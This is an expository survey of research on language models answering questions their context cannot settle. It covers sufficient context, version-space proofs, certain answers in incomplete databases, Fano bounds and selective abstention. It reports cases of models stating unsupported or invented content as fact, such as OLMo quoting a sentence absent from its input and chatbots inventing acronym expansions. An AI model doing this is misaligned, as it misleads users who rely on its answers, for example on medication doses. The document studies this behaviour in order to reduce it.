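# Answering questions with insufficient context: guarantees of correctness and unsupported model outputs

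## When the available information settles a question

The available information settles a question when only one answer follows from it. When several answers remain possible, no method of interpreting the information can guarantee the right one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give one definite answer in both cases. Researchers have tried to work out what guarantees are possible for unsettled questions, why models answer them anyway, and what would make them stop.

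*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives this example. A vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg/kg of prednisone, a steroid, and the owner asks a model how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A 10 kg dog would get 50 mg and a 30 kg dog 150 mg, so "100 mg" would be a guess, even if the dog turned out to weigh 20 kg. Without guessing, the model could answer "5 mg for each kilogram she weighs", which is all the prescription settles, or ask how much she weighs.

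Both of these replies count as abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues use the word broadly to include replies that say "I don't know", add caveats, answer only part of the question or point out what makes it unanswerable. They also include clarification requests, which ask the user for the missing detail. They exclude refusals to help on grounds of safety, policy or copyright.

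### Context and memory

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. According to Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, developers build this ability by first training the model to continue a very large body of text, then training it further to follow instructions and be helpful. The model stores what it retains in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic, in *Parametric memory and context*, calls this store parametric memory. This memory ends at a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the model has no training data.

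The model's other source is its context, meaning everything it receives with the question, such as instructions, documents, images and earlier turns of the conversation. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares this to a working memory.

A model's memory and its context can each fill gaps in the other. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a question about the star of the film *Claudine's Return* and the role she played on the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The documents list the actresses but not their sitcom roles, so the model has to remember those. A system can also search the web or a document collection and add what it finds to the context, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. This helps with obscure facts and events after the model's training cutoff. Sharpton and colleagues caution that search changes which mistakes to look out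 for, since a model can misread a source it has found.

Only the owner knows the dog's weight, so no search will find it. A language model still generates text when it lacks the information it needs, and an invented detail reads as fluently as an accurate one. In one example from Kirichenko and colleagues, the model OLMo 7B received a single sentence about a college counselor advising Betty and James, and was asked which student wanted to major in science or engineering. It chose Betty and supported this by quoting a sentence about her plans that was not in the text.

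### Sufficient context

A retrieval system can give a wrong answer because the model fails to use good documents or because the documents do not contain the answer. To separate these two explanations, Joren and colleagues needed a test of the documents themselves. In their prose definition, context is sufficient if it contains all the information necessary for a definitive answer, and insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Applying the test requires only the question and the context, not the correct answer.

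A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) use the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places Room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient. A passage explaining that 404 errors appear when a page has moved or its address contains a typo is relevant but doesn't answer the question. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) grades context more finely, as unsupported, partial, minimally sufficient or redundant. Partial context can mention all the relevant people but lack the fact that links them.

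Two examples show what Joren and colleagues count as sufficient context. In the first, the question is where Bob was born, and the context says only that his mother was born in New York. That is insufficient, because mothers and sons can have different birthplaces. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. In the second, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context says he lives in Paris, which could be the French capital or the town in Texas. If the context also says that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend, they accept it as sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. They call the conclusion "almost certain", which is accurate because a Texan on holiday could take the same train. Their standard is what a sensible reader would accept, which is slightly weaker than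 proof.

The formal version of the definition is looser. It counts a context C as sufficient for a question Q exactly when some answer A′ is plausible for Q given C. By "plausible", Joren and colleagues mean that A′ is the right kind of thing (a place, if the question asks for a birthplace) and need not be true. Taken literally, the formula counts the context about Ali as sufficient even before anyone mentions a train, because "France" is a plausible answer, and the context about Bob as sufficient because "New York" is. Joren and colleagues clearly do not intend this. Their examples rule out rival answers, but the formula omits this condition. In *SILICA*, Xu and Guan (2026) add it. They start from a declared list of possibilities, keep every one that fits the evidence, and call a question answerable only if all of those yield the same answer.

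Another of the examples fits the prose definition poorly. Someone asks what sport Mia plays, and the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues call this context sufficient, reasoning that it holds the answer whichever Mia the user means. It supports a reply that covers both women, much like "5 mg for each kilogram", but not the reply "basketball" alone.

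### What can be missing

Kirichenko and colleagues sort the questions that call for abstention into six overlapping kinds. More context would cure some of them and not others, as five of the kinds make clear:

| What is wrong | Example | Would more context cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The question lacks a detail | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament, a US college sports competition? | Yes, if the user names the team |
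| The supplied material lacks a detail | What does the University of Chicago hold every February? (The passage covers events at other times of year.) | Yes, if a fuller passage has the answer |
| Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | No |
| The premise is false | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | No, but it can expose the mistake |
| The model's knowledge is out of date | What is the current audience score of a television series? | Yes, with a recent source |

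The remaining kind of question is subjective, such as who is the most innovative inventor of our time. No document can settle one, though a user can supply a standard for judging it.

A question is underspecified when it omits a detail on which its answer depends. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) distinguishes a phrase that lacks a component it needs, a word or name that could refer to more than one thing, and an expression whose general meaning is clear but whose exact meaning varies with perspective or level of detail. In all of these cases, the user is the natural person to ask. When the missing detail should have come from a document, asking the user may not help, but another search may. If a question falsely assumes that Orwell wrote a particular book, for example, there is no answer to find, and the supported reply is a correction.

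A model can also fail when it has all the information it needs. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "data uncertainty", where a question has no unique answer because it is ambiguous or incomplete, from "model uncertainty", where a unique answer exists but the model cannot reach it without help. A mathematics olympiad problem contains everything needed to solve it, so asking the user for more information would be pointless, but a computing tool might help. Ren and colleagues also class factual questions posed without any documents as model uncertainty, since a search could find the answers. Whether information is missing therefore depends on what counts as available: the words of the question, the whole context, the model's memory, or everything that anyone has written down.

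### True, supported, confident

People easily confuse an answer's truth, its support, and the model's confidence in it. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, while its support depends on the available information. The model's confidence shows in its wording or in the probability it assigns to the answer.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction. *The Analysis of Knowledge* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the traditional analysis, in which a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Without justification, even a true belief "may as well be a lucky guess", as *Gettier Problems* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Justification can require less than sufficient context does, since good evidence for a belief may not rule out every alternative.

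Models sometimes guess correctly by luck. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a model that does not know someone's birthday and guesses "September 10", which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A blind guess on a yes-or-no question has a 1-in-2 chance. A definite answer that the available information does not determine is unsupported, even if it is true.

An answer can also be supported by the available information and still be false. If the vet's file records the wrong weight, a dose calculated from it follows from the evidence but is wrong. The passage about Room 404 is sufficient whether or not its story is true. For this reason, *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about places, separates faithfulness to supplied information from correctness. A grader who checks only the final answer cannot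 tell whether a model that answered correctly used the information or ignored it.

A sensible level of confidence in an answer can be mistaken for support from the available information. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares a calibrated model to a weather forecaster whose 70% forecasts of rain are followed by rain about 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so it doesn't show that any single answer is supported. Suppose 70% of people whose mothers come from New York were also born there. A model that answers "New York" for all of these people, with 70% confidence, is perfectly calibrated, even though a mother's origin doesn't establish where her child was born.

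Xu and Guan distinguish confidence, which concerns the model's chance of being right, from "identifiability", which is whether the evidence fixes the answer and depends on the evidence, the question and the list of possibilities. They conclude that when the evidence doesn't settle a question, the correct reply is to say so rather than to guess with lower confidence. That seems right for a question about a dose of medicine, but a best guess may be useful elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues point out that the harm from errors varies a great deal. For example, a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator.

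Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. When they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, they got three different wrong expansions, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also applies it to content that merely lacks support, and uses "confabulation" for cases where a model answers without sufficient knowledge and may give a different answer the next time. Under the narrower definition, a dose of "100 mg" that is correct only because the dog happens to weigh 20 kg is unsupported but not a hallucination. Joren and colleagues found that models often answer correctly on insufficient context, so a study that counts only falsehoods would miss many such lucky guesses.

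### Kinds of evidence

Proofs can show that the available information does not settle a question. Xu and Guan show that if two possibilities fit all the evidence but give different answers, no method that sees only that evidence can guarantee the right answer in every case. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) applies the same idea to context length. To prove that a context is too short to settle a question, it is enough to construct two continuations that are consistent with the context but give different answers. Other proofs limit how often a system errs when it may abstain, or derive, under simplifying assumptions, which mistakes a training method or scoring rule encourages. None of these proofs establishes how often users ask questions that the context cannot settle, or how a particular model responds to them.

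To find out what causes a model's replies to change, researchers need experiments, and the cleanest compare two items that differ in one respect. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deletes a single example from a solvable language puzzle to make it unsolvable, so a systematic change in a model's replies can be attributed to the deletion. Tests with incomplete documents are closer to working search systems, but researchers must judge case by case whether the documents were sufficient. Studies of users can show which details people leave out in practice and what they do with the reply. Comparisons such as AbstentionBench cover many models and many kinds of question, but the models differ in size, data and training all at once, so these comparisons seldom show why two models perform differently.

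Researchers can look for signs that a model registers missing information in its hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) report in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that a simple linear classifier can often detect an unanswerable question from these states. However, the signal it detects may not affect what the model writes. Researchers can test the model's behavior more directly by changing the instructions, the grading or the training while keeping the rest the same. They then check whether the model abstains more often and whether it still answers the questions that its context settles.

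## Proofs that some questions allow no guaranteed answer

A method guarantees an answer only if its answer is correct in every case that fits the evidence. No method can do this for the owner's question, because two dogs of different weights can both be on 5 mg/kg of prednisone and have different correct answers.

### The possibilities that remain

In the argument that Xu and Guan set out, the members of the declared set of possibilities that fit the evidence E form the version space, V(E). Each of these survivors, h, gives the question q an answer, f(h, q). The supported answers are all the different answers that the survivors give:

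A(q, E) = { f(h, q) : h in V(E) }

The evidence settles the question when this set has exactly one member.

For the dog, let the declared set contain every weight from 2 kg to 80 kg. The prescription rules out none of them. A dog that weighs w kg needs 5w mg, so the supported answers range from 10 mg to 400 mg.

The same evidence can settle one question and leave another open. One puzzle that Xu and Guan wrote to test language models concerns an invented language with eight features, each with two possible values, which makes 256 possible languages. A logical rule in the puzzle admits 128 of them, and three dictionary entries ("pudo" means red, "levu" means see and "reze" means dog) cut these to 16. In all 16 languages "helu" means fox, so the evidence settles its meaning. But sentences begin with the subject in eight of the languages and with the verb in the other eight, so the word order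 stays open.

### Why no method can be right in both cases

Xu and Guan's Proposition 1 covers any method that sees only the declared set, the evidence and the question. If there is more than one supported answer, no such method can guarantee the right one for every possibility in the version space. The proof is short:

1. Pick two different supported answers, a and b.
2. By definition, one survivor has the answer a and another has the answer b.
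3. Both survivors fit the evidence, so the method receives the same input whichever of them is true.
4. Given the same input, the method gives the same reply.
5. One definite reply cannot equal both a and b, so the method is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

Suppose two owners ask a model what dose to give their dogs, using the same words and leaving out the dog's weight. One dog weighs 10 kg and needs 50 mg, and the other weighs 30 kg and needs 150 mg. If the model answers "50 mg" to both, the larger dog gets a third of the dose she needs. An answer of "150 mg" would give the smaller dog three times the dose she needs, and "100 mg" is wrong for both.

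Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different replies, but this randomness doesn't make a guarantee possible. If a model replies "50 mg" with probability p, it replies "150 mg" with probability at most 1 − p, and these cannot both exceed one half. The model therefore gives the right dose no more than half the time for at least one of the dogs. With k supported answers, its chance of being right is at most 1/k in at least one case.

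None of these steps depends on how the method works or how long it runs. A larger model, a longer chain of reasoning or a vote among a thousand copies would start from the same input. The owner has to supply new evidence, such as the dog's weight.

A language model also uses information it learned in training, so that information must count as part of the evidence. General facts about dogs are the same for both owners, so they don't distinguish the two cases. If the owner had named a breed, the model could use information about that breed to rule out some possible weights for the dog, but dogs of the same breed still differ in weight.

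The proof rules out a guarantee of correctness, but a guess can still be right. In the language puzzle, Xu and Guan's program had secretly picked a language that puts the subject first, so a model that guessed this would have been right. Xu and Guan would still mark the guess as an error, because eight of the surviving languages put the verb first. The proof applies only to methods that must give a definite answer. A method that abstains whenever the survivors disagree avoids the contradiction in the proof's last step.

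### Who decides what is possible

Proposition 1 holds relative to the declared set of possibilities. Removing possibilities can settle an open question. For example, if the set contains only dogs that weigh 20 kg, the answer is 100 mg. Adding the removed possibilities back can reopen the question. If the set omits the true possibility, the remaining possibilities may all give the same false answer.

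Xu and Guan include the set in every puzzle, so the model and the grader use the same list. They do not claim that their evidence identifies one language among all conceivable human languages.

Someone asking a question in ordinary language has certain possibilities in mind but seldom lists them. A model's developers influence which others it takes into account, and researchers who label test questions as answerable or unanswerable choose their own set. When Joren and colleagues accepted a train ride from Paris to Marseille as enough to establish that Ali lives in France, they excluded the possibility that Ali was on holiday from Texas. Someone who included that possibility would label the same context insufficient. Proposition 1 doesn't determine which label is right, because it applies only after someone has chosen the set of possibilities.

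Calling a context insufficient is therefore partly a judgement about which possibilities deserve attention. But any list with two different weights leaves the dose open, and nothing in the owner's message would justify listing just one. The harm a mistake could do also matters. Ignoring small dogs could lead to an overdose, whereas ignoring Texan tourists does little harm.

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, described two assumptions about what to conclude when a database doesn't mention something. Under the closed-world assumption, anything that the database does not imply is false. For example, an airline lists all its flights, so a reader who finds no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse concludes that it doesn't. Under the open-world assumption, the reader can't tell from the missing entry whether the flight connects the two cities.

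The choice between the closed-world and open-world assumptions can change an answer. Reiter gives the example of a database with four teachers, a, b, c and d, which records that a and b teach student B. Under the closed-world assumption, c and d are the teachers who do not teach B. The database supports no answer under the open-world assumption, because c and d might teach B without anyone having recorded it. Imieliński (1999), reviewing *On Closed World Data Bases*, called these "equally reasonable ways of interpreting the database content".

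The same choice arises for a model when a hotel's web page lists its facilities without mentioning a pool. The answer "no pool" is justified if the list is assumed to be complete, but otherwise the page must be treated as insufficient.

### Answers that hold in every completion

Database researchers were studying missing information long before chatbots existed. They consider every possible way of filling the gaps. Each filled-in version is called a completion, or a possible world in the textbook chapter *Incomplete Information*. A certain answer to a query is one that is true in every completion. The set of completions corresponds to the version space, and a certain answer corresponds to one on which all the remaining hypotheses agree.

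Imieliński and Lipski, in *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases* (1984), give this example, here with question marks for the unknown values:

| Supplier | Location | Product | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | London | Nails | ? |
| Brown | ? | Bolts | ? |
| Jones | ? | Nuts | 40,000 |

If someone asks which suppliers are in London, Smith is a certain answer, but Brown and Jones are not, because either could be elsewhere. In general, Imieliński and Lipski run the query on every completion and keep only the results that appear every time.

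They wanted a database system to be safe, meaning that it never yields an incorrect conclusion, and complete, meaning that it yields every valid conclusion its query language can express. A system that always returned nothing would be safe but not complete.

Completeness is hard to achieve because a method that discards everything uncertain after each step can miss answers that follow from the evidence. Suppose someone asks for all suppliers who are either in London or outside it. Brown, whose city is unknown, belongs on this list in every completion. But a system that lists the suppliers certainly in London, lists those certainly outside it, and then merges the two lists will miss Brown. Imieliński and Lipski proved that tables with plain blanks cannot store the two intermediate lists without this kind of loss.

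One remedy is to name the unknown values. Another of their tables records that teacher x gives the databases course on both Monday and Thursday. The table doesn't identify x, but the same person certainly teaches on both days.

Finding a certain answer can take a lot of computation. Imieliński and Lipski showed that checking whether a condition holds in every completion includes, as a special case, checking whether a logical formula is true for all values of its variables. No known method is fast for every formula. More computation can therefore help find an answer that the evidence determines, but it cannot settle a question that the evidence leaves open.

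The owner's question has no certain answer in milligrams, but some weaker replies, such as conditional answers, hold in every completion. Imieliński and Lipski let each row of a table carry a condition, so a table can record that either Smith in London or Brown in New York supplies nails, but not both. For the dog, "50 mg if she weighs 10 kg" is certain, and "5 mg for each kilogram she weighs" combines all such conditionals.

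A list of alternatives can be certain to contain a correct answer even when no single alternative is certain to be correct. In another of Reiter's examples, four people are each in one of two cities, B or V, and the database records the locations of only the first two. The answer to the query "Where is everybody?" gives the first two people's cities and places each of the others "either in B or V". Reiter called this kind of answer indefinite and required the list to be minimal, so that removing any alternative would make it uncertain. Similarly, if the owner has two dogs, weighing 10 kg and 30 kg, and doesn't say which one is ill, the reply is "50 mg or 150 mg".

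The closed-world assumption leads to a contradiction on data like these. The database does not imply that the third person is in B or that she is in V, so the assumption treats both claims as false. This contradicts the record that everyone is in one city or the other. Reiter used a smaller case of the same kind to show that the assumption can make a consistent database inconsistent.

When a question asks for a number, the guaranteed answer may be a range. *Scalar Aggregation in FD-Inconsistent Databases* discusses a table whose records contradict each other. A student number that should belong to one person is listed under the name D. Singh for two jobs and F. Chen for a third. Repairing the table by keeping Singh's rows gives a count of two jobs, while keeping Chen's gives one. The paper therefore weakens the answer to the smallest range that covers both repairs, from 1 to 2. Similarly,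 if the dog weighs between 10 kg and 30 kg, her dose is between 50 mg and 150 mg.

A reply that is guaranteed to be correct can still be of little use. "Some amount of prednisone" is correct in every completion but doesn't specify a dose, and nobody could safely measure one out from "between 50 mg and 150 mg". The formula is more helpful because the owner can weigh the dog and calculate the exact dose.

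### How often the best guess is wrong

Proposition 1 concerns the worst case. If 99% of the owners who sent this message had a 20 kg dog, a model that always replied "100 mg" would be right 99% of the time, but its answer would still not be guaranteed correct. In *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, Scarlett and Cevher (2019) distinguish methods that must do well whatever the truth is from methods that must do well on average, given probabilities for the different possibilities. The version space does not include those probabilities, so an average-case result needs an extra assumption.

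Once the probabilities are available, choosing the most probable answer gives the lowest error rate that any method with the same information can achieve. That error rate is 1 minus the answer's probability. Suppose a question has eight candidate answers, all equally likely initially, and the context rules out four without favoring any of the rest. Each remaining answer has a probability of 25%, so the best guess is wrong 75% of the time.

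Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A choice among n equally likely answers involves log₂ n bits, so the question began with 3 bits of uncertainty. The context removed 1 bit, leaving 2. Scarlett and Cevher show that reliably identifying one of many possibilities takes roughly as many yes-or-no observations as there are bits of uncertainty. Here, the user could remove the remaining uncertainty by answering two well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

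Fano's inequality converts remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate, which is useful when the best guess is hard to work out directly. Let U be the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that remains after someone has seen the guess. Let n be the number of candidates and e the error rate. Then

U ≤ b(e) + e × log₂(n − 1)

where b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). Scarlett and Cevher explain the formula by imagining someone who has seen the guess and wants to find the true answer. This person can first ask whether the guess is right, which involves b(e) bits of uncertainty. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, n − 1 candidates remain, and choosing among them involves at most log₂(n − 1) bits.

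In the example, U is 2 and n is 8, so the smallest error rate that satisfies the inequality is about 37%. This is a correct lower bound, but it is only about half the true error rate of 75%. The inequality uses only the number of bits and the number of candidates, and 2 bits of uncertainty can be spread over eight candidates in other ways. If one answer had a probability of 63% and the other seven about 5% each, the best guess would be wrong only 37% of the time.

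Scarlett and Cevher also give a conditional version, which counts only the candidates that are still possible. With n = 4, the right-hand side reaches 2 bits only when e is 75%, where b(e) is about 0.81 and e × log₂ 3 is about 1.19. The lower bound on the error is therefore 75%, which exactly equals the error of the best guess. As with the version space, the result depends on which possibilities one counts.

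Researchers often use a simpler form of the inequality. When all n candidates are equally likely at first, the error rate is at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ n, where I is the number of bits that the guess reveals about the answer. In the example, I is at most 1, so the error rate is at least 33%. With only two candidates, this form gives no useful lower bound, so Scarlett and Cevher recommend the full inequality in that case.

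The guess can contain at most 1 bit of information about the truth because the context supplied only 1 bit. By the data processing inequality, a guess that depends on the truth only through the available evidence cannot contain more information about the truth than the evidence does. A better algorithm can make fuller use of the evidence, but it cannot reduce the error below the minimum the evidence allows.

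### What a model can do in a single pass

*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, September 2025) applies Fano's inequality to language models that write their reasoning and answer in a single pass. It studies multi-hop questions, which require a model to link several facts from different parts of a text.

Their theorem compares the demand of a task with the capacity of the model's output. The demand, β, is the uncertainty about the answer given the question and the context. The capacity, C, is the entropy of the output, which measures how much information the text can carry. Reading the output can remove at most C bits of uncertainty, and Fano's inequality limits what remains:

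β − C ≤ b(e) + e × log₂(n − 1)

If β exceeds C, perfect accuracy is impossible. When the candidates are about equally likely, Wan and colleagues simplify the limit on accuracy to (C + 1)/β. This limit stays at 100% until β reaches C + 1, then falls, a pattern they call the "Accuracy Cliff".

A model may fail because the context lacks the necessary information, or because the context contains it but the model cannot process all of it in one pass. The theorem is weak for the first kind of failure and does not apply to the second.

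If the context lacks the information, β is above zero and the theorem is true, but the minimum error rate it gives is far too low. In the example with eight candidates, β is 2 bits. The theorem allows perfect accuracy for any output that can carry 2 bits, even a single word, but the best guess is wrong 75% of the time. The output comes from the question, the context and perhaps some randomness, so it cannot reduce the uncertainty no matter how long it is. Fano's inequality without subtracting C gives a higher minimum error rate.

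If the context settles the answer, β is zero. The left-hand side of the formula is then zero or negative, and the theorem places no limit on accuracy. Wan and colleagues still expect errors in this case, because a long text with many linked facts is hard to process in one pass. To represent this, they use an effective demand that grows with the length of the context, L, and the number of linked facts, or hops, h:

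β = β₀ + α × L × γ^(h − 1)

This formula is an assumption about what makes a task difficult. It does not follow from the theorem's definition of β, so the proof does not establish a limit on how much available information one pass can carry.

Wan and colleagues' evidence for such a limit comes from experiments with 7,200 generated questions, which had one to four hops and contexts of 500 to 10,000 tokens. Every context contained the necessary facts, scattered among similar but irrelevant statements. They tested two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. When Qwen3-14B reasoned step by step in one pass, its score on four-hop questions fell from 0.98 in the shortest contexts to 0.09 in the longest, where 1 is perfect. The model was failing to use facts it had been given.

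These scores lie close to the predicted curve, but this is weak support for the theory because Wan and colleagues fitted the curve's four constants to the same scores. They did this separately for each prompting method, using 24 averages each time. The close fit shows that a curve of this shape can describe the decline, but it doesn't show that limited output capacity causes it.

They also built a system called InfoQA, which splits a question into single-hop questions, puts each to the model in a separate call and discards the earlier reasoning. On four-hop questions with 8,000-token contexts, InfoQA raised the score from 0.17 to 0.69. Averaged over all questions with two to four hops, it scored 0.86, compared with 0.73 for step-by-step reasoning in one pass. Splitting the question works here because the text contains the fact each call needs. It would not help with the dog's dose, since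 no call could find her weight.

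## Proofs of what abstaining can guarantee

A model that cannot find out the dog's weight can still avoid giving a wrong dose by declining to name one. In pattern recognition, where a system sorts inputs into categories, researchers call this the reject option. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for using it and related the error rate to the rejection rate. Later researchers proved limits on how often a system gives a wrong answer when it is allowed to abstain.

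### When answering beats abstaining

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L points. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − L × (1 − p) points on average. This is more than 0 exactly when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. It is 50% when L is 1, 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. If errors carry no penalty, the threshold is 0, and a guess never scores worse than abstaining.

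A higher threshold removes errors, but it also removes correct answers. For example, a model might be given 100 questions. Its best answer has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 80% on 30, 60% on 20 and 30% on 10. The table shows the model's coverage (the share of questions it answers) and its selective risk (the share of its answers that are wrong).

| Cost of an error (L) | Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
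|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 23% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 18% |
| 3 | 75% | 70% | 11% |
| 9 | 90% | 40% | 5% |

It can be hard to quantify the harm of an error. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of deciding when an autopilot should hand control back to the driver. A developer can instead cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or require a certain coverage and minimize the risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all of these aims lead to the same kind of strategy. The system picks its best answer, gives it if the expected loss is below a cutoff, and abstains if it is above. Questions exactly at the cutoff may need a random choice. With a 10% cap on selective risk in the example above, the model should answer the 40 safest questions and a random 20 of the next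 30, which gives 6 expected errors in 60 answers.

This rule maximizes a score, and it allows unsupported answers. In the earlier case where 99% of the owners have a 20 kg dog, a model should reply "100 mg" when L = 9 and abstain only if L is above 99.

The rule also needs an accurate p. A model that is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer when L is 9, and lose 3 points per question on average. Franc and colleagues show that a score that isn't a true probability can still be useful if it ranks questions correctly by risk. Someone must then find the right cutoff, usually by testing the model on questions with known answers.

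### Answering only when every possibility agrees

Under strong assumptions, a system that can abstain can avoid errors altogether. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study a learner that sees examples with correct yes-or-no labels and then classifies new cases. The learner starts with a declared set of rules, assumed to include the true one, and keeps only the rules that fit every example, which are called the version space. It answers a new case only if all the remaining rules agree on it. Because the labels are correct, the true rule is always among those remaining, so every answer is correct.

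*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) illustrates this with a bar where one regular, the instigator, starts a fight on any night when he or she is there and another regular, the peacemaker, is not. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who the instigator and peacemaker are. If the regulars are Ann, Ben and Cal, there are six ways to assign the two roles.

On the first night, Ann and Ben come without Cal. Some of the six assignments imply a fight and others imply peace, so the learner abstains. A fight breaks out, so Cal must be the peacemaker and the instigator must be Ann or Ben, which leaves two assignments. If Ben and Cal come the next night, both assignments imply peace, and the learner can predict it without having identified the instigator. If Ann then comes alone, the two assignments imply different outcomes, so the learner abstains again.

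El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no method that guarantees zero error can answer more cases than this one. The remaining rules disagree on any additional case, and Xu and Guan's Proposition 1 rules out a guarantee of correctness there.

The price is coverage. With N rules in the declared set and m random examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that coverage is at least

1 − (N × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

with probability 1 − δ. For 128 rules, 1,000 examples and a δ of 5%, the learner answers at least 91% of new cases. With only 100 examples the formula promises just 8%. For comparison, a standard result covers a learner that always answers, using any rule that fits the examples. After 1,000 examples its error rate is at most 0.8%, again with 95% probability. Removing that last 0.8% of errors can therefore mean abstaining on up to 9% of cases.

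When the declared set is infinite, coverage may be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which the rules are straight lines that separate two groups of points, and the points lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other. However many examples the learner has seen, two lines that fit them all will put any new point on opposite sides, so the learner always abstains and therefore never errs.

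Zero error is guaranteed only if the examples contain no mistakes and the true rule is in the declared set. Suppose Ann and Ben both start fights, which none of the six assignments allows. Their first night together still ends in a fight, and so does Ann's night alone. The learner concludes that Ann is the only instigator, so when Ben comes alone, it wrongly predicts peace instead of abstaining.

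A single false record can do the same damage. If the owner's notes wrongly list the first night as peaceful, the learner discards the true assignment and will predict peace the next time Ann and Ben come without Cal.

In *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), Wiener and El-Yaniv drop the assumption that some rule in the set is perfect, and they get a weaker guarantee as a result. They show that, under a technical condition, a learner that may abstain can match the performance of the best rule in the set, which is a modest guarantee if that rule is often wrong.

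### Limiting the number of "I don't know" replies

Li and colleagues' "knows what it knows" framework limits both errors and abstentions. A learner faces a series of questions, which an opponent may choose to be as difficult as possible. It must answer each one to within a set accuracy or reply "I don't know". When it replies "I don't know", it then sees the true answer. A run fails if even one answer is inaccurate. The probability of failure must stay below a chosen level, and the number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a limit fixed in advance.

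The version-space method meets both requirements when the declared set is finite and the feedback has no errors. The learner abstains only when at least two remaining rules give different answers, so the true answer always eliminates at least one rule. With N rules, it can abstain at most N − 1 times. A bar with ten regulars has 90 possible assignments, so the learner abstains at most 89 times. A learner that only memorized the outcome for each group of customers might abstain 1,024 times.

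A learner can also find better options by identifying what its evidence leaves undetermined. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a traveler must find the cheapest of three routes. The middle route costs 13. After taking it, a learner that makes a plausible guess about the other two estimates that they cost 14 each, so it takes the middle route forever, even though the top route costs 12. A learner that tracks which costs its evidence determines would detect that the cost of part of the top route is still unknown, and try that route.

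However, a learner that is not allowed to make mistakes may have to abstain many times. Suppose it must work out which of 40 yes-or-no conditions all have to hold for an outcome to occur. A learner that is allowed mistakes can guess "no" when unsure and err at most 41 times, but one that isn't may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2²⁰ times, or about a million. Noise also increases the number of abstentions. To estimate a biased coin's chance of heads to within 5 percentage points with 95% probability, Li and colleagues' method abstains for 738 tosses.

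The framework also assumes that the truth lies in the declared set. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, call this a major limitation and study a version that relaxes it. Feedback is a further obstacle for chatbots, because a chatbot that says "I don't know" may never learn the answer. The limit also applies to a fixed rule that the learner gradually discovers, whereas learning one dog's weight doesn't reveal the weight of the next owner's dog.

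### Testing a cutoff on questions with known answers

Nobody can list all the possibilities behind an ordinary question to a language model, so most guarantees for these models rely on a calibration set, a sample of questions with known answers. Researchers treat the model as a black box and measure how often its answers to these questions are wrong.

Suppose a developer fixes a confidence cutoff in advance and runs the model on a random calibration set. The model answers 300 of the questions and makes no errors. If its true selective risk were b, the probability of 300 correct answers would be (1 − b)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives b = 0.99%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the selective risk is at most about 1%. Three errors among the 300 answers would raise this bound to about 2.6%.

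The same formula is not valid if the developer chose the cutoff by looking at the same results, because anyone can get zero errors by setting the cutoff just above the model's most confident mistake. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by searching in a limited number of steps and dividing the permitted 5% chance of failure among them. With a calibration set of 1,000 questions, their search takes ten steps, so zero errors in 300 answers gives an upper bound of about 1.8% on the error rate.

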